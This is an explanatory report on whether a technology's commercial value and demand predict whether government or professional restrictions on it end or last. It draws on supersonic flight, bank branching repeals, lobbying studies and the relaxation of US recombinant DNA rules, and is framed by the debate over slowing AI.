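# Commercial value and demand as predictors of whether technology slowdowns last

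## The claim and the kinds of value it involves

Governments, professions and companies have often held back new technologies by banning or regulating them, refusing to fund research on them, or agreeing among themselves to wait. Some of these delays ended within a few years, and others have lasted half a century. One common explanation for the difference is that restrictions tend to last unless the technology is worth a lot to buyers and sellers. People now use this explanation to predict whether anyone could slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) for long.

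Engineered insulin shows why the idea is attractive. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1976 the US government set strict rules for the laboratories it funded. In 1978 researchers got bacteria to make human insulin, a possible replacement for the pig and cattle insulin that people with diabetes then injected. US regulators approved the drug in 1982, and by then the government had dropped or loosened most of the 1976 rules.

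The slowdown in supersonic airliners, by contrast, lasted. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil flight faster than sound over the United States, to protect people on the ground from sonic booms. Only two airlines bought the Anglo-French Concorde. The ban remained after Concorde stopped flying, and the FAA did not propose repealing it until *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Supersonic travel had a small number of rich passengers, whereas insulin had millions of patients and a drug industry behind it.

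The pair is suggestive but proves little. The ban closed a large market to Concorde, which may partly explain why so few airlines wanted the aircraft. "Worth a lot" could also mean several things, some of which lead to opposite predictions.

### Restrictions, slowdowns and how they end

In this report, a restriction is any law, rule, funding limit, professional norm or voluntary halt that keeps a technology below the pace or scale it would otherwise reach. A ban on a machine that nobody wants to build doesn't count, because it holds nothing back. A slowdown is the delay a restriction causes in the technology's development or use. A slowdown is lasting if it is still in effect ten years after it began.

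The ten-year cut-off is a convention, and a different one would reclassify some cases, but it usefully separates "lasting" from "permanent". Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. That slowdown was lasting by any ordinary standard, though it wasn't permanent.

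Much of the writing on this subject is about whether slowdowns are permanent. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years, found about 40, and concluded that bans only postpone. That may be right, but Kelly's cases include a century without guns in Japan and three centuries without exploration ships in Ming China. The claim about commercial value needs to explain postponements that long. Kelly also argued that bans have grown shorter as technology has sped up, using a chart of how long each one lasted. The chart includes only bans that have ended, so a recent ban can appear on it only if it was short. At least part of the trend therefore comes from how Kelly drew up the sample.

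A restriction can turn out in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- The authorities repeal it, or loosen it until it no longer binds. Most of the recombinant DNA rules went this way.
- It stays, and the technology grows under it. American drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and they have built an enormous industry all the same.
- It stays, and the technology stalls, as supersonic passenger flight over the United States did.

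Medicines show the problem with confusing these. Drug regulation survived great commercial value if we judge by whether it was repealed, but value overcame it if we judge by the industry's sales. Both descriptions are accurate. The slowdown may also be a lasting one, because medicines reach patients years later than they would have without trials, however much they earn.

### Five kinds of value

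A hypothetical product illustrates the different meanings of "worth a lot". Suppose a company develops a hull coating that cuts the fuel cargo ships burn. If every cargo ship used it, the benefit would be $20 billion a year. Of that, $8 billion would be cleaner air and slower warming, which nobody can charge for. Another $9 billion would reach customers through slightly cheaper goods, as competition between shipping lines lowered freight charges. The company and the shipping lines would keep the remaining $3 billion as profit. But three years after launch, only one ship in fifty has the coating, because port authorities worry about its effect on shellfish.

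| Kind of value | Meaning | The hull coating |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | Everything a technology is worth to everyone, including benefits nobody can charge for | $20 billion a year |
| Capturable value | The part of total value that identifiable firms or people could collect as profit or income | $3 billion a year |
| Consumer value | The benefit that final buyers notice and would miss if the product disappeared | Close to zero |
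| Expected value | Profit or benefit that people forecast from a technology not yet on sale | $3 billion a year in profit, if the company's forecast before launch is right about everything |
| Realized value | Profit or benefit that a technology already delivers | Nothing at launch; $60 million a year in profit three years later |

Shoppers receive $9 billion, but that is only about a dollar a year for each person on Earth, and no shopper would notice losing it. This explains the entry for consumer value. Unlike the other three kinds of value, expected and realized value are about time, so either word can be applied to any of the three. For example, the coating has an expected total value of $20 billion and an expected profit of $3 billion.

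Suppose that in the year before launch, a government proposes to ban the coating. The pressure against the ban could be quite weak, because nobody owns the benefits to the air, shoppers will never hear of the matter, and the company has forecast sales but not yet made any. An economist who adds up the total value might miss this and predict that the ban will soon collapse.

Real technologies show gaps of this size. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of the benefit of new technology American businesses outside farming kept as extra profit between 1948 and 2001. He concluded that consumers received almost all of the benefit. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, innovators took about 7% of the benefit in the first year. Their share then shrank by about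 20% a year as patents ran out and competitors copied them or brought out something better. Over the whole life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2%.

This is an average, and industries vary widely. Knowledge about weather forecasting is public, so forecasters can keep hardly any of the value of a better forecast. Drug companies have strong patents on well-defined products and may keep a large share. Companies selling two technologies with the same total value could therefore have very different amounts of money to spend on a fight over a restriction.

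Forecasts can also be badly wrong, as Nordhaus showed with the boom in computer and telecommunications shares in the late 1990s. If entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the gains from faster innovation, a $6 trillion rise in the value of their companies would have been justified, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. At the capture rates Nordhaus estimated, the justified rise was $400 billion, so investors seem to have expected about fifteen times too much value. This matters for the history of restrictions because people lobby based on what they expect to earn, and a mistaken forecast can influence them as much as a correct one until they discover the mistake.

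### Where the question comes from

The present dispute is mostly about whether anyone can hold back a technology when the incentives to build it are strong. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can do so permanently. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed which technologies humanity will develop and in what order, and bans only delay them.

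They argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when two conditions hold: it has no close substitute, and it offers its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Countries could restrict nuclear power, they wrote, because coal, gas, oil and hydroelectric power do much the same job for nearly the same price. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that cloning would take many decades to give a country any meaningful edge, so a single generation of abstaining from it is little evidence against their claim.

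Three years earlier, Grace had also asked whether large economic incentives make a technology unavoidable, and answered no. She argued that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Jeffrey Heninger argued similarly in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that bans or crushing regulation have stopped progress in one industry while the rest of society carried on.

Grace and Heninger both worked on this at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop and what it may do. The group set out to collect evidence through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It defines a resisted temptation as a situation in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly fall on that actor. A firm that drops a product because the public finds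 it immoral might qualify, but one that drops it for fear of being sued does not. The group wants to learn when such concerns can overcome large, concrete incentives, and for each case it aims to record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance. It hopes to use this evidence to help predict how attitudes to potentially dangerous AI systems might affect the course of AI development.

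The definition depends on capturable value, which has been the hardest part to establish. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the first three case studies, gives uncertainty about who could have captured the value as the group's biggest reason for doubting that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, asked in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) whether delaying or giving up a powerful but risky technology would be viable if humanity's long-term future required it, and when such restraint has been possible in the past. His survey is wider than the AI Impacts project. It includes technologies that governments dropped because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, as well as those they dropped out of concern about harm. Maas has estimated that the longlist has about 160 candidate cases,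 many of which still need proper study.

None of these collections can show how often restrictions fail to last. AI Impacts and Maas searched for technologies that people held back, and Kelly searched for bans. Each collection can show that such cases exist, but estimating a rate would require a list of valuable technologies chosen without regard to what happened to them. Nobody in this dispute has produced one.

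### What would count for and against the claim

Since the claim is about a tendency, one exception does not refute it. But it should be possible to say beforehand which cases would count against it. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, objected that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable, because if people could have developed a technology and did not, defenders of the position can always say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. Maas described the same habit among people who look back at abandoned weapons. They tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

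The way out is to measure value by something other than the outcome. Forecasts and investments from the time of the restriction will serve, as will sales in a country that did not impose it, or the price buyers paid for the nearest substitute. With such a measure in hand, a case supports the claim if:

- capturable or consumer value was high, the restriction stopped binding within ten years, and the people who stood to gain had pushed for that; or
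- value was already low before the restriction began, and the slowdown lasted.

A case counts against it if:

- capturable or consumer value was high and the slowdown still bound after ten years; or
- the technology was worth little to anyone and the restriction fell quickly anyway.

Cheap, quick repeals of the last sort get little attention, but they would suggest that restrictions are simply fragile, whatever the money involved.

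A valuable technology that grew under a restriction doesn't fit neatly in either list. It counts against the simple claim if the rules kept delaying products, but it is also evidence that strict rules and large profits can coexist. The two conditions from Mechanize also need separate treatment, because a technology that stayed restricted while a cheap substitute was available counts against the simple claim but not against Barnett and colleagues' version. Their version is harder to refute, but it also covers fewer technologies.

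Even a restriction that ends when predicted may have ended for a reason other than commercial demand. In its 2026 proposal, the FAA cited increased interest in supersonic flight as one reason to lift its ban. It also cited new aircraft technology and flight techniques that keep the sonic boom from reaching the ground. The agency had said in 1973 that such flights might one day be possible. Demand may have moved the regulators, the harm may have shrunk, or the prospect of sales may have attracted funding for the engineering that reduced the harm. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing who asked for the change, what they stood to earn at the time, and whether the evidence about the danger had changed before they asked.

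## How demand becomes pressure against a restriction

If commercial demand helps end restrictions, it does so by giving people reasons to act against them. In the usual account, firms invest because they expect sales. Their investors and staff then have something to lose, so they lobby, sue, move abroad or redesign the product. Buyers complain about what they can't have. Officials find the restriction increasingly hard to maintain and eventually give in. Any of these steps can fail, and a valuable technology can then stay restricted for a long time.

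### Where the chain can break

If port authorities limit the hull coating to a few trial ships, investors who expect large profits might still pay for a factory and for better versions of the coating. But if they expect the limit to last and hold down sales, they may invest elsewhere, and then there would be no factory owner to oppose the limit. The chemistry may also be too undeveloped for more money to improve the coating.

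Once the factory exists, its owners have a stake in repealing the restriction, and so do chemists who have spent ten years on the coating. How hard they fight depends on what else they could do. If the factory could quickly switch to making ordinary ship paint, the owners would lose little by giving up.

People with a stake can fight the limit or avoid it. They might lobby the port authorities or sue them. They might sell in countries without the limit, although this helps little if the ships have to dock at ports that have it. They might also find a formula that spares the shellfish. A company that does so no longer needs a repeal and may even want the limit to stay, because it keeps out competitors who use the old formula.

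Every shipping line would benefit from repeal whether or not it had helped pay for a joint campaign, so each may leave the work to others. *When Olson Meets Dahl* presents a mathematical model of lobbying in which a group forms efficiently if its members know how much the others want a policy; otherwise, members free ride and the group loses influence.

Buyers add to the pressure against a restriction only if they know what they are missing. A shipping line that has seen a rival's fuel bill fall will complain, but shoppers who don't know about the savings will not. Many buyers who do know what they are missing would not complain if they had a good substitute.

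Officials then weigh the complaints against what might happen if they gave in. Threats to move jobs abroad make the limit harder to keep. But officials would be blamed if the shellfish died after a repeal, and fishing towns can lobby too. Some statutes also give officials little freedom to give in, however many people complain.

### Evidence that expected sales draw invention

Economists have studied the link between expected sales and investment more than any other part of the chain. Demand pull is the tendency of expected sales to draw research, investment and political effort towards a technology. Most of the evidence on it is about research.

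The economist Jacob Schmookler made the classic case that demand drives invention. His 1962 progress report, *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, covered patents in railroading, farming, paper making and petroleum refining, and his book *Invention and Economic Growth* followed in 1966. Schmookler reasoned that many people are able to invent and that they turn to whatever promises a profit. A bigger market promises more profit and brings more inventive people into contact with the problems that need solving.

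*Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) describes Schmookler's main test and repeats it on new data. Schmookler had counted patents on equipment according to the industry that would use it, for up to 23 industries between 1936 and 1950. Industries that invested more in equipment attracted more inventions, almost in proportion, and investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation between industries. The match was closest when Schmookler compared investment with patent applications two years later, so patenting seemed to follow investment. Sorting patents by the industry that produced the invention gave a much weaker result, with sales accounting for only about 43% of the variation. Schmookler attributed this to differences in knowledge, since firms in fields such as chemicals and electronics had more science to draw on.

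Scherer's test covered 245 manufacturing industries and 8,875 patents that large American companies obtained in 1976 and 1977. It found the same relationship, but investment accounted for only about 54% of the variation in equipment patents. For patents on industrial materials, the best measure of demand accounted for about 20%. The two-year delay also did not appear. Scherer thought this might be due to chance or to inventors anticipating the demand. But without the delay, it is harder to rule out that good inventions were attracting the investment.

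In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) had already criticized the wider literature on demand and invention. They argued that many studies defined "demand" so broadly that it bore little resemblance to the economic concept and included influences other than demand. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they also objected that researchers had chosen cases by their outcome and had confused the spread of a product with its invention. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand matters, but argued that invention also depends on what scientists and engineers know how to do.

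Their complaint about definitions applies to restrictions too. If "demand" includes every reason for a repeal, even new evidence that the technology is safe, then demand causes every repeal by definition.

*Market Size in Innovation* (2004), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, uses changes in the population's age to better separate cause from effect. High sales could be a result of invention as easily as a cause, because good drugs attract buyers. But the age of the population has little to do with which drugs companies happen to discover. As the American baby boomers grew older, the market for young people's drugs shrank and the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew. Acemoglu and Linn worked out how much each age group used each category of drug and held that pattern fixed. They then calculated how changes in each age group's size and income would alter the potential market,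 and compared the results with the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved.

When the potential market for a drug category grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. The rise was about 6% with generic copies included, and 4% to 6% for drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market. A 1% rise in the potential market also went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales. The timing suggested that companies had begun their research 10 to 20 years before the market changed.

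Need alone does not have this effect. Acemoglu and Linn cite Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on malaria because the people who suffer from it can pay so little. They also cite Amy Finkelstein's work on US policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, such as coverage of flu vaccination from 1993 by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Companies then ran more clinical trials of new vaccines against the diseases those policies covered.

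Acemoglu and Linn were not modelling restrictions, but their equations suggest how one could stop the chain before it starts. In simplified form, the number of new drugs a year in a category is

n = δπ − r, or zero if that would be negative.

Here π is the yearly profit from selling the best drug in the category, δ is the number of new drugs that a dollar of research yields, and r is the interest rate. More profit brings more drugs, but research stops if profit falls below r/δ. A rule that halved expected profit might therefore cut research by about half in a very large market. In a small market, it might end research, leaving no company with a reason to campaign for repeal.

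### From invention to repeal

These studies explain why people invent things, but not why governments repeal restrictions. In Acemoglu and Linn's data, more new drugs appeared where the market grew, while companies still needed the FDA's approval to sell them.

One explanation comes from the theory of pressure groups, in which well-organized groups use the power of the state to gain at the expense of larger, more scattered ones. Five firms with $200 million each at stake will usually push harder than a million people with $1,000 each, although the total is the same. *What Drives Deregulation?* (Kroszner and Strahan, 1999) associates the theory with Sam Peltzman (1976) and Gary Becker (1983), among others.

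In Becker (1983), *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, the policy outcome depends partly on how efficiently each group turns effort into pressure and how much influence extra pressure brings. It also depends on deadweight cost, a loss that nobody gains from. As this cost grows, the groups a policy favours push less hard for it, and the people it harms push harder against it. A technology's total value therefore has some influence, because banning a very useful technology creates a large deadweight cost. But the people who bear the loss have to notice it and organize. Policy therefore depends mostly on how much value someone can capture, weighed against the effort of those who want the restriction to stay.

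Kroszner and Strahan tested the theory on repeals of state banking limits. Many US states used to stop banks from buying other banks and turning them into branches, which protected small local banks from large ones. Of the 39 states that still had such limits in 1970, 36 had lifted them by 1992, after an average wait of 15.8 years. Kroszner and Strahan estimated how a state's circumstances changed its chance of repeal in a given year. For each factor, they compared states one standard deviation apart, roughly a typical difference between states.

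Repeal came about 4.7 years later in states where small banks held a larger share of banking assets, and about 2.4 years later where small banks were in better financial health than large ones. States with more small firms, which depend on banks for credit, repealed their limits about three years sooner. The interest depositors received was unrelated to the timing. Kroszner and Strahan suggest that individual depositors may have expected to gain little or been unable to form an effective lobby.

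Technology helped to start the repeals. Cash machines, and money-market funds that offered cheque-writing, helped customers get around the restrictions by making it easier to do without a local bank. Local monopolies were then worth less, so small banks had less reason to defend them. Meanwhile, better credit scoring gave large banks more to gain from entering local markets.

Limits on bank branches are an imperfect guide to restrictions on risky technologies. States had adopted many of the limits to protect the revenue they collected from banks, and governors could lift them without risking a laboratory accident. Kroszner and Strahan also acknowledge that pressure-group theory has been better at explaining why such rules begin than why they end.

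*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) examines 538 energy policies that came before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008, 8.4% of which became law. Kang estimated that a group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances of becoming law by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody else lobbied. Rival lobbies cancelled out a fifth of the direct effect, and the average change in a policy's chances was only 0.05 percentage points.

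The lobbying was still profitable, with average returns that Kang estimated at 137% to 152%. An average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group, so changing its chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points was worth at least $6 million. Firms can profit from lobbying that rarely changes the law, so a large campaign against a restriction is weak evidence that the restriction will soon be lifted.

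People defending the existing rules may also have an advantage. Lobbying lowered the chance of passing the Waxman-Markey bill, an American proposal to cap greenhouse gas emissions, from 55% to 42%, according to research covered in Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain. If this pattern holds beyond one bill, a technology's makers will find it easier to block a new restriction than to remove an old one, because other businesses may have come to depend on the old one and would lose from its removal.

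### A worked example

Suppose a restricted technology would be worth $10 billion a year, and the restriction has a 5% chance of repeal each year. The restriction would then last 20 years on average (1 ÷ 0.05). If a $1 billion campaign raised the yearly chance to 15% and it stayed there, the average would fall to about seven years (1 ÷ 0.15).

Whether firms would pay for the campaign depends on how much of the value they can capture. Suppose they are cautious, and count only the extra 10 percentage points in the first year and ten years of profit after a repeal, without discounting. Then:

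expected gain = 0.10 × 10 years × $10 billion a year × share captured

Firms that capture half the value gain an expected $5 billion, so they pay for the campaign, while firms that capture 5% gain only $0.5 billion and don't. Firms break even if they capture 10%. Suppose opponents run their own campaign, which cuts the extra chance of repeal from 10 points to 2.

| Share of value captured | Yearly profit after repeal | Expected gain without opposition | Expected gain with opposition |
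|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |

With opposition, even firms that capture half the value only break even.

The example is greatly simplified. It treats the firms as one. If 20 equal firms shared the $5 billion, each would gain $250 million, and none would pay for a $1 billion campaign alone. It also assumes that profits begin at once and stay level, whereas Nordhaus found that innovators' share of the benefit shrinks every year. It keeps the yearly chance of repeal constant, although that chance rose over time in the states Kroszner and Strahan studied. The price of influence, $100 million per percentage point, is invented. It is 40 times Kang's minimum, though Kang's estimate is for much smaller changes to ordinary energy policies. If influence were cheaper,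 a campaign could be worthwhile even if firms captured less of the benefit.

The most important simplification is counting only the first year. If a single campaign permanently raised the chance of repeal, repeal would come about 13 years sooner on average. Before discounting, that would be worth about $6.7 billion even to firms that captured only 5% of the value, so they would pay for the campaign after all. Low capture therefore protects a restriction best when firms have to keep paying to maintain the pressure.

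### When value favours the restriction

Firms already in a market may also spend money to keep a restriction that is profitable for them. The small banks defended branching limits for this reason. Insurers had a similar motive in states where banks could sell insurance, since a bank with many branches would compete more strongly with them. In those states, a larger insurance industry was associated with a delay of about 3.5 years in lifting the limits, though this result weakened when Kroszner and Strahan allowed for regional differences.

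Governments can also have a financial interest. In the early nineteenth century, a dozen states got more than 10% of their revenue from banks, through charter fees, taxes and shares. Banks from other states paid them no charter fees, so the states kept those banks out.

The same interests can form around a new technology. Companies that sell an older product may support a ban on its replacement. A company that already has permission to sell may want permission to stay hard for competitors to get. Drug regulation, for example, can become a barrier to entry in this way. Such a company's sales can grow for decades while it lobbies to keep the rule.

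A more valuable market gives outsiders more reason to attack a restriction and protected firms more reason to defend it. Economists disagree about which effect is stronger. George Stigler's theory suggests that high profits could make the protected firms fight harder, while Becker's suggests that the waste that goes with those profits could make the rule harder to keep. Kroszner and Strahan used the interest rates on bank loans as a rough measure of what limits on bank branching cost borrowers. The rates had no clear effect on when states lifted their limits. But in 1991, when the House of Representatives voted 210 to 208 to allow branches across state lines, members from states with expensive loans were somewhat more likely to vote in favour.

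## Recombinant DNA: rules relaxed in expectation of products

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA with an enzyme and joining a piece from one organism to DNA from another, often a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. Bacteria can take up the joined DNA and then copy it whenever they divide. If the added piece contains a gene, the bacteria may also make that gene's protein.

US officials relaxed most of the restrictions on recombinant DNA research before any medicine made with the technique was on sale. If money helped end the slowdown, it was mainly money people expected to make, since hardly anyone had earned any yet. But evidence that the research was safer than biologists had feared arrived during the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

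### From a pause to federal rules

The commercial promise was public before the pause began. In 1973 John Morrow, a graduate student at Stanford University, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to put frog DNA into bacteria. The bacteria copied the DNA and began to transcribe it into RNA. Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that this excited some people and alarmed others. Bacteria that could transcribe a frog gene might also transcribe the gene for human insulin, or a gene from a cancer-causing virus. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day produce large supplies of insulin for people with diabetes.

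Two months later Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought beforehand. Cohen and Boyer both signed. In November, with the pause still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on their method.

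The choice of bacterium added to the worry because most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. The strain they used, K-12, seemed too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but nobody knew whether new genes could change that, or whether K-12 might pass them to hardier strains.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes Berg's recollection that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. The meeting settled on four levels of containment:

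- **Minimal:** lab coats, no food or drink in the laboratory, and prompt disinfection of anything contaminated.
- **Low:** restricted access as well, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce a fine spray.
- **Moderate:** gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, and bacteria and plasmids that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. This level covered unidentified DNA from warm-blooded animals.
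- **High:** airlocks, showers, a change of clothes, and filtering or burning of the exhaust air.

The participants agreed not to do some experiments for the time being, including growing ten litres or more of culture if the recombinant DNA could make something harmful. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, according to Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Cohen was one of them, as was James Watson, who had signed the call for the pause.

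The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American research of this kind, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference. In June 1976 it issued its own guidelines, which were stricter than Asilomar's, as the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged. NIH set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. It also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, allowed the standard K-12 strain. EK2 required a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the added DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this. Cloning the insulin gene from human DNA required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

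Local governments could add their own restrictions. In 1976, scientists argued for and against the research at a hearing before the mayor and city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* names Maxine Singer and Mark Ptashne as defenders of the research and Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard as critics. The city halted the riskier work for several months while a board of mostly ordinary citizens studied it. In 1977 Cambridge allowed the research under an ordinance that added health monitoring and extra containment to NIH's requirements.

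Congress came close to passing a law to regulate recombinant DNA research. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, counted 12 such bills in the Congress of 1977–78 in his paper *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Some would have stopped the research pending a risk assessment, and others would have licensed laboratories. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. The scientists had been indifferent until then, but they and their professional bodies soon lobbied hard against the legislation. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor of the House or Senate.

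Their failure probably shortened the slowdown. NIH could change its guidelines by publishing a proposal, hearing comments and making a decision, whereas changing a statute would have required another vote in Congress.

### The race to make insulin

In March 1975 the US patent office made an initial decision to allow most of Stanford's claims on the method. This encouraged Boyer, who founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines came out. By mid-1976 Genentech had $100,000 of venture capital to spend on cloning the insulin gene.

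Genentech's two main rivals both had trouble with the rules. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, caught up in the Cambridge dispute, went to a P4 laboratory in Britain, where it cloned only rat genes. At UCSF, a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory during this period reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

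Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. The guidelines were strict about natural animal DNA because a fragment might carry an unknown virus, a risk that a gene built from scratch by chemists would avoid. In February 1977 Genentech therefore arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to make an insulin gene chemically. Riggs later said the controversy had influenced the change of plan.

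This was an example of routing around a restriction, or reaching the market despite it through another product, place, legal route or source of funds. Genentech announced in December 1977 that its bacteria had made somatostatin, a small human hormone, from a synthetic gene, and in September 1978 that they had made human insulin. Eli Lilly, which already sold animal insulin, then signed a contract with Genentech. Yi argues that a different group might have won the race if Asilomar had never happened.

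The rule was slowing down rivals who used natural DNA but did not restrict Genentech's own method, so the company now had little reason to campaign against it.

### What changed before the first sale

Setting the rules beside the business shows how early the relaxations came.

| Date | Rules | Business |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists call for a pause on two kinds of experiment | Stanford applies for a patent in November |
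| February 1975 | Asilomar proposes four levels of containment and defers the most dangerous experiments | The patent office initially allows most of the method claims in March |
| June 1976 | NIH sets levels P1 to P4 and grades EK1 to EK3 | Genentech is two months old |
| December 1978 | NIH lowers containment for many experiments and exempts others as harmless | Genentech has made insulin in bacteria, and Lilly has signed a contract |
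| January 1980 | NIH lowers physical containment for many K-12 experiments, and many researchers need only notify a local committee | No engineered medicine is on sale |
| November 1980 | NIH lowers containment for further types of host cell | Genentech sold shares to the public in October |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts K-12 experiments from the guidelines | Lilly is testing engineered insulin in people |
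| April 1982 | NIH keeps the remaining guidelines mandatory for institutions it funds, with prior review of certain experiments | US regulators approve the insulin in October |

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. The July 1981 exemption therefore freed most of the field at once, 15 months before the approval of insulin. Three months before the exemption, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) still described "efforts" to manufacture the drug.

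Investors also committed money before there were sales. In October 1980 Genentech, which had no medicine on the market, offered a million shares at $35 each, and the price more than doubled on the first day. Two legal changes that year made it easier to profit from the technology. In June the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent living things made in a laboratory, and in December the Bayh–Dole Act encouraged universities to patent inventions from federally funded research.

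### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

The 1976 guidelines applied only to research that NIH paid for. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants, but a company spending its own money could legally ignore them. Johnson reports that most companies complied anyway. One supplier of the cutting enzymes had shown similar caution during the pause, enclosing a notice that customers must not use them for the deferred experiments.

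Companies had several reasons to cooperate. Open defiance would have strengthened the case for a law, and Congress was still considering one in 1980, when a new bill proposed requiring privately funded laboratories to report their work to the government. A lawyer at Asilomar had also warned that researchers who caused harm could face lawsuits. Drug companies had a further reason after the guidelines were revised in December 1978. Peterson recounts that Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, instructed the FDA to announce that it would approve a recombinant product only if the developer had followed the guidelines. Following them was therefore no longer voluntary for companies that planned to sell drugs.

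The ten-litre limit on cultures mattered much more to companies than to universities, because ten litres is plenty for most laboratory research but far too little for a factory. The 1978 guidelines barred larger volumes unless researchers had thoroughly characterized the DNA and shown that it contained no harmful sequences, though NIH could make exceptions. Genentech and Lilly voluntarily sent their plans to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which also wrote safety standards for large-scale production. Because the committee normally met in public, companies worried that it might expose their trade secrets, and its members had to decide whether to review such plans in private.

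In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters wrote that Fredrickson was satisfied that the committee had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. Manufacturers with the committee's approval could reassure neighbours, investors and the FDA, so they had some reason to want to keep the committee even as the rules were relaxed.

### Commercial pressure or safety evidence

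The historian Susan Wright has made the fullest case that interests brought the controls down. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), which examines the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, she argues that the dispute ended because governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public pressed their interests, not because anyone solved the technical problems. Fredrickson and other participants put more weight on what biologists learned about the hazards.

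If commercial pressure was the decisive reason for relaxing the rules, the relaxations should have come faster as products came closer to market, companies should have asked for them, and officials should have relaxed the rules even where the risk was still unclear. If evidence about the risk was decisive, the relaxations should have followed particular findings and gone furthest for the organisms that scientists understood best.

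Some of the sequence fits well with the explanation that NIH relaxed its rules because of evidence about the risks. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12 and its plasmids, and concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH published its proposed revision three months later, before Genentech had even announced somatostatin. In January 1978 virus experts met at Ascot in England and judged that viral DNA inside K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less so. NIH then changed the draft again.

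Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, now called introns, which bacteria cannot remove. A stray piece of natural animal DNA was therefore unlikely to produce a working protein in K-12. Yi lists this among NIH's reasons for relaxing the rules in late 1978.

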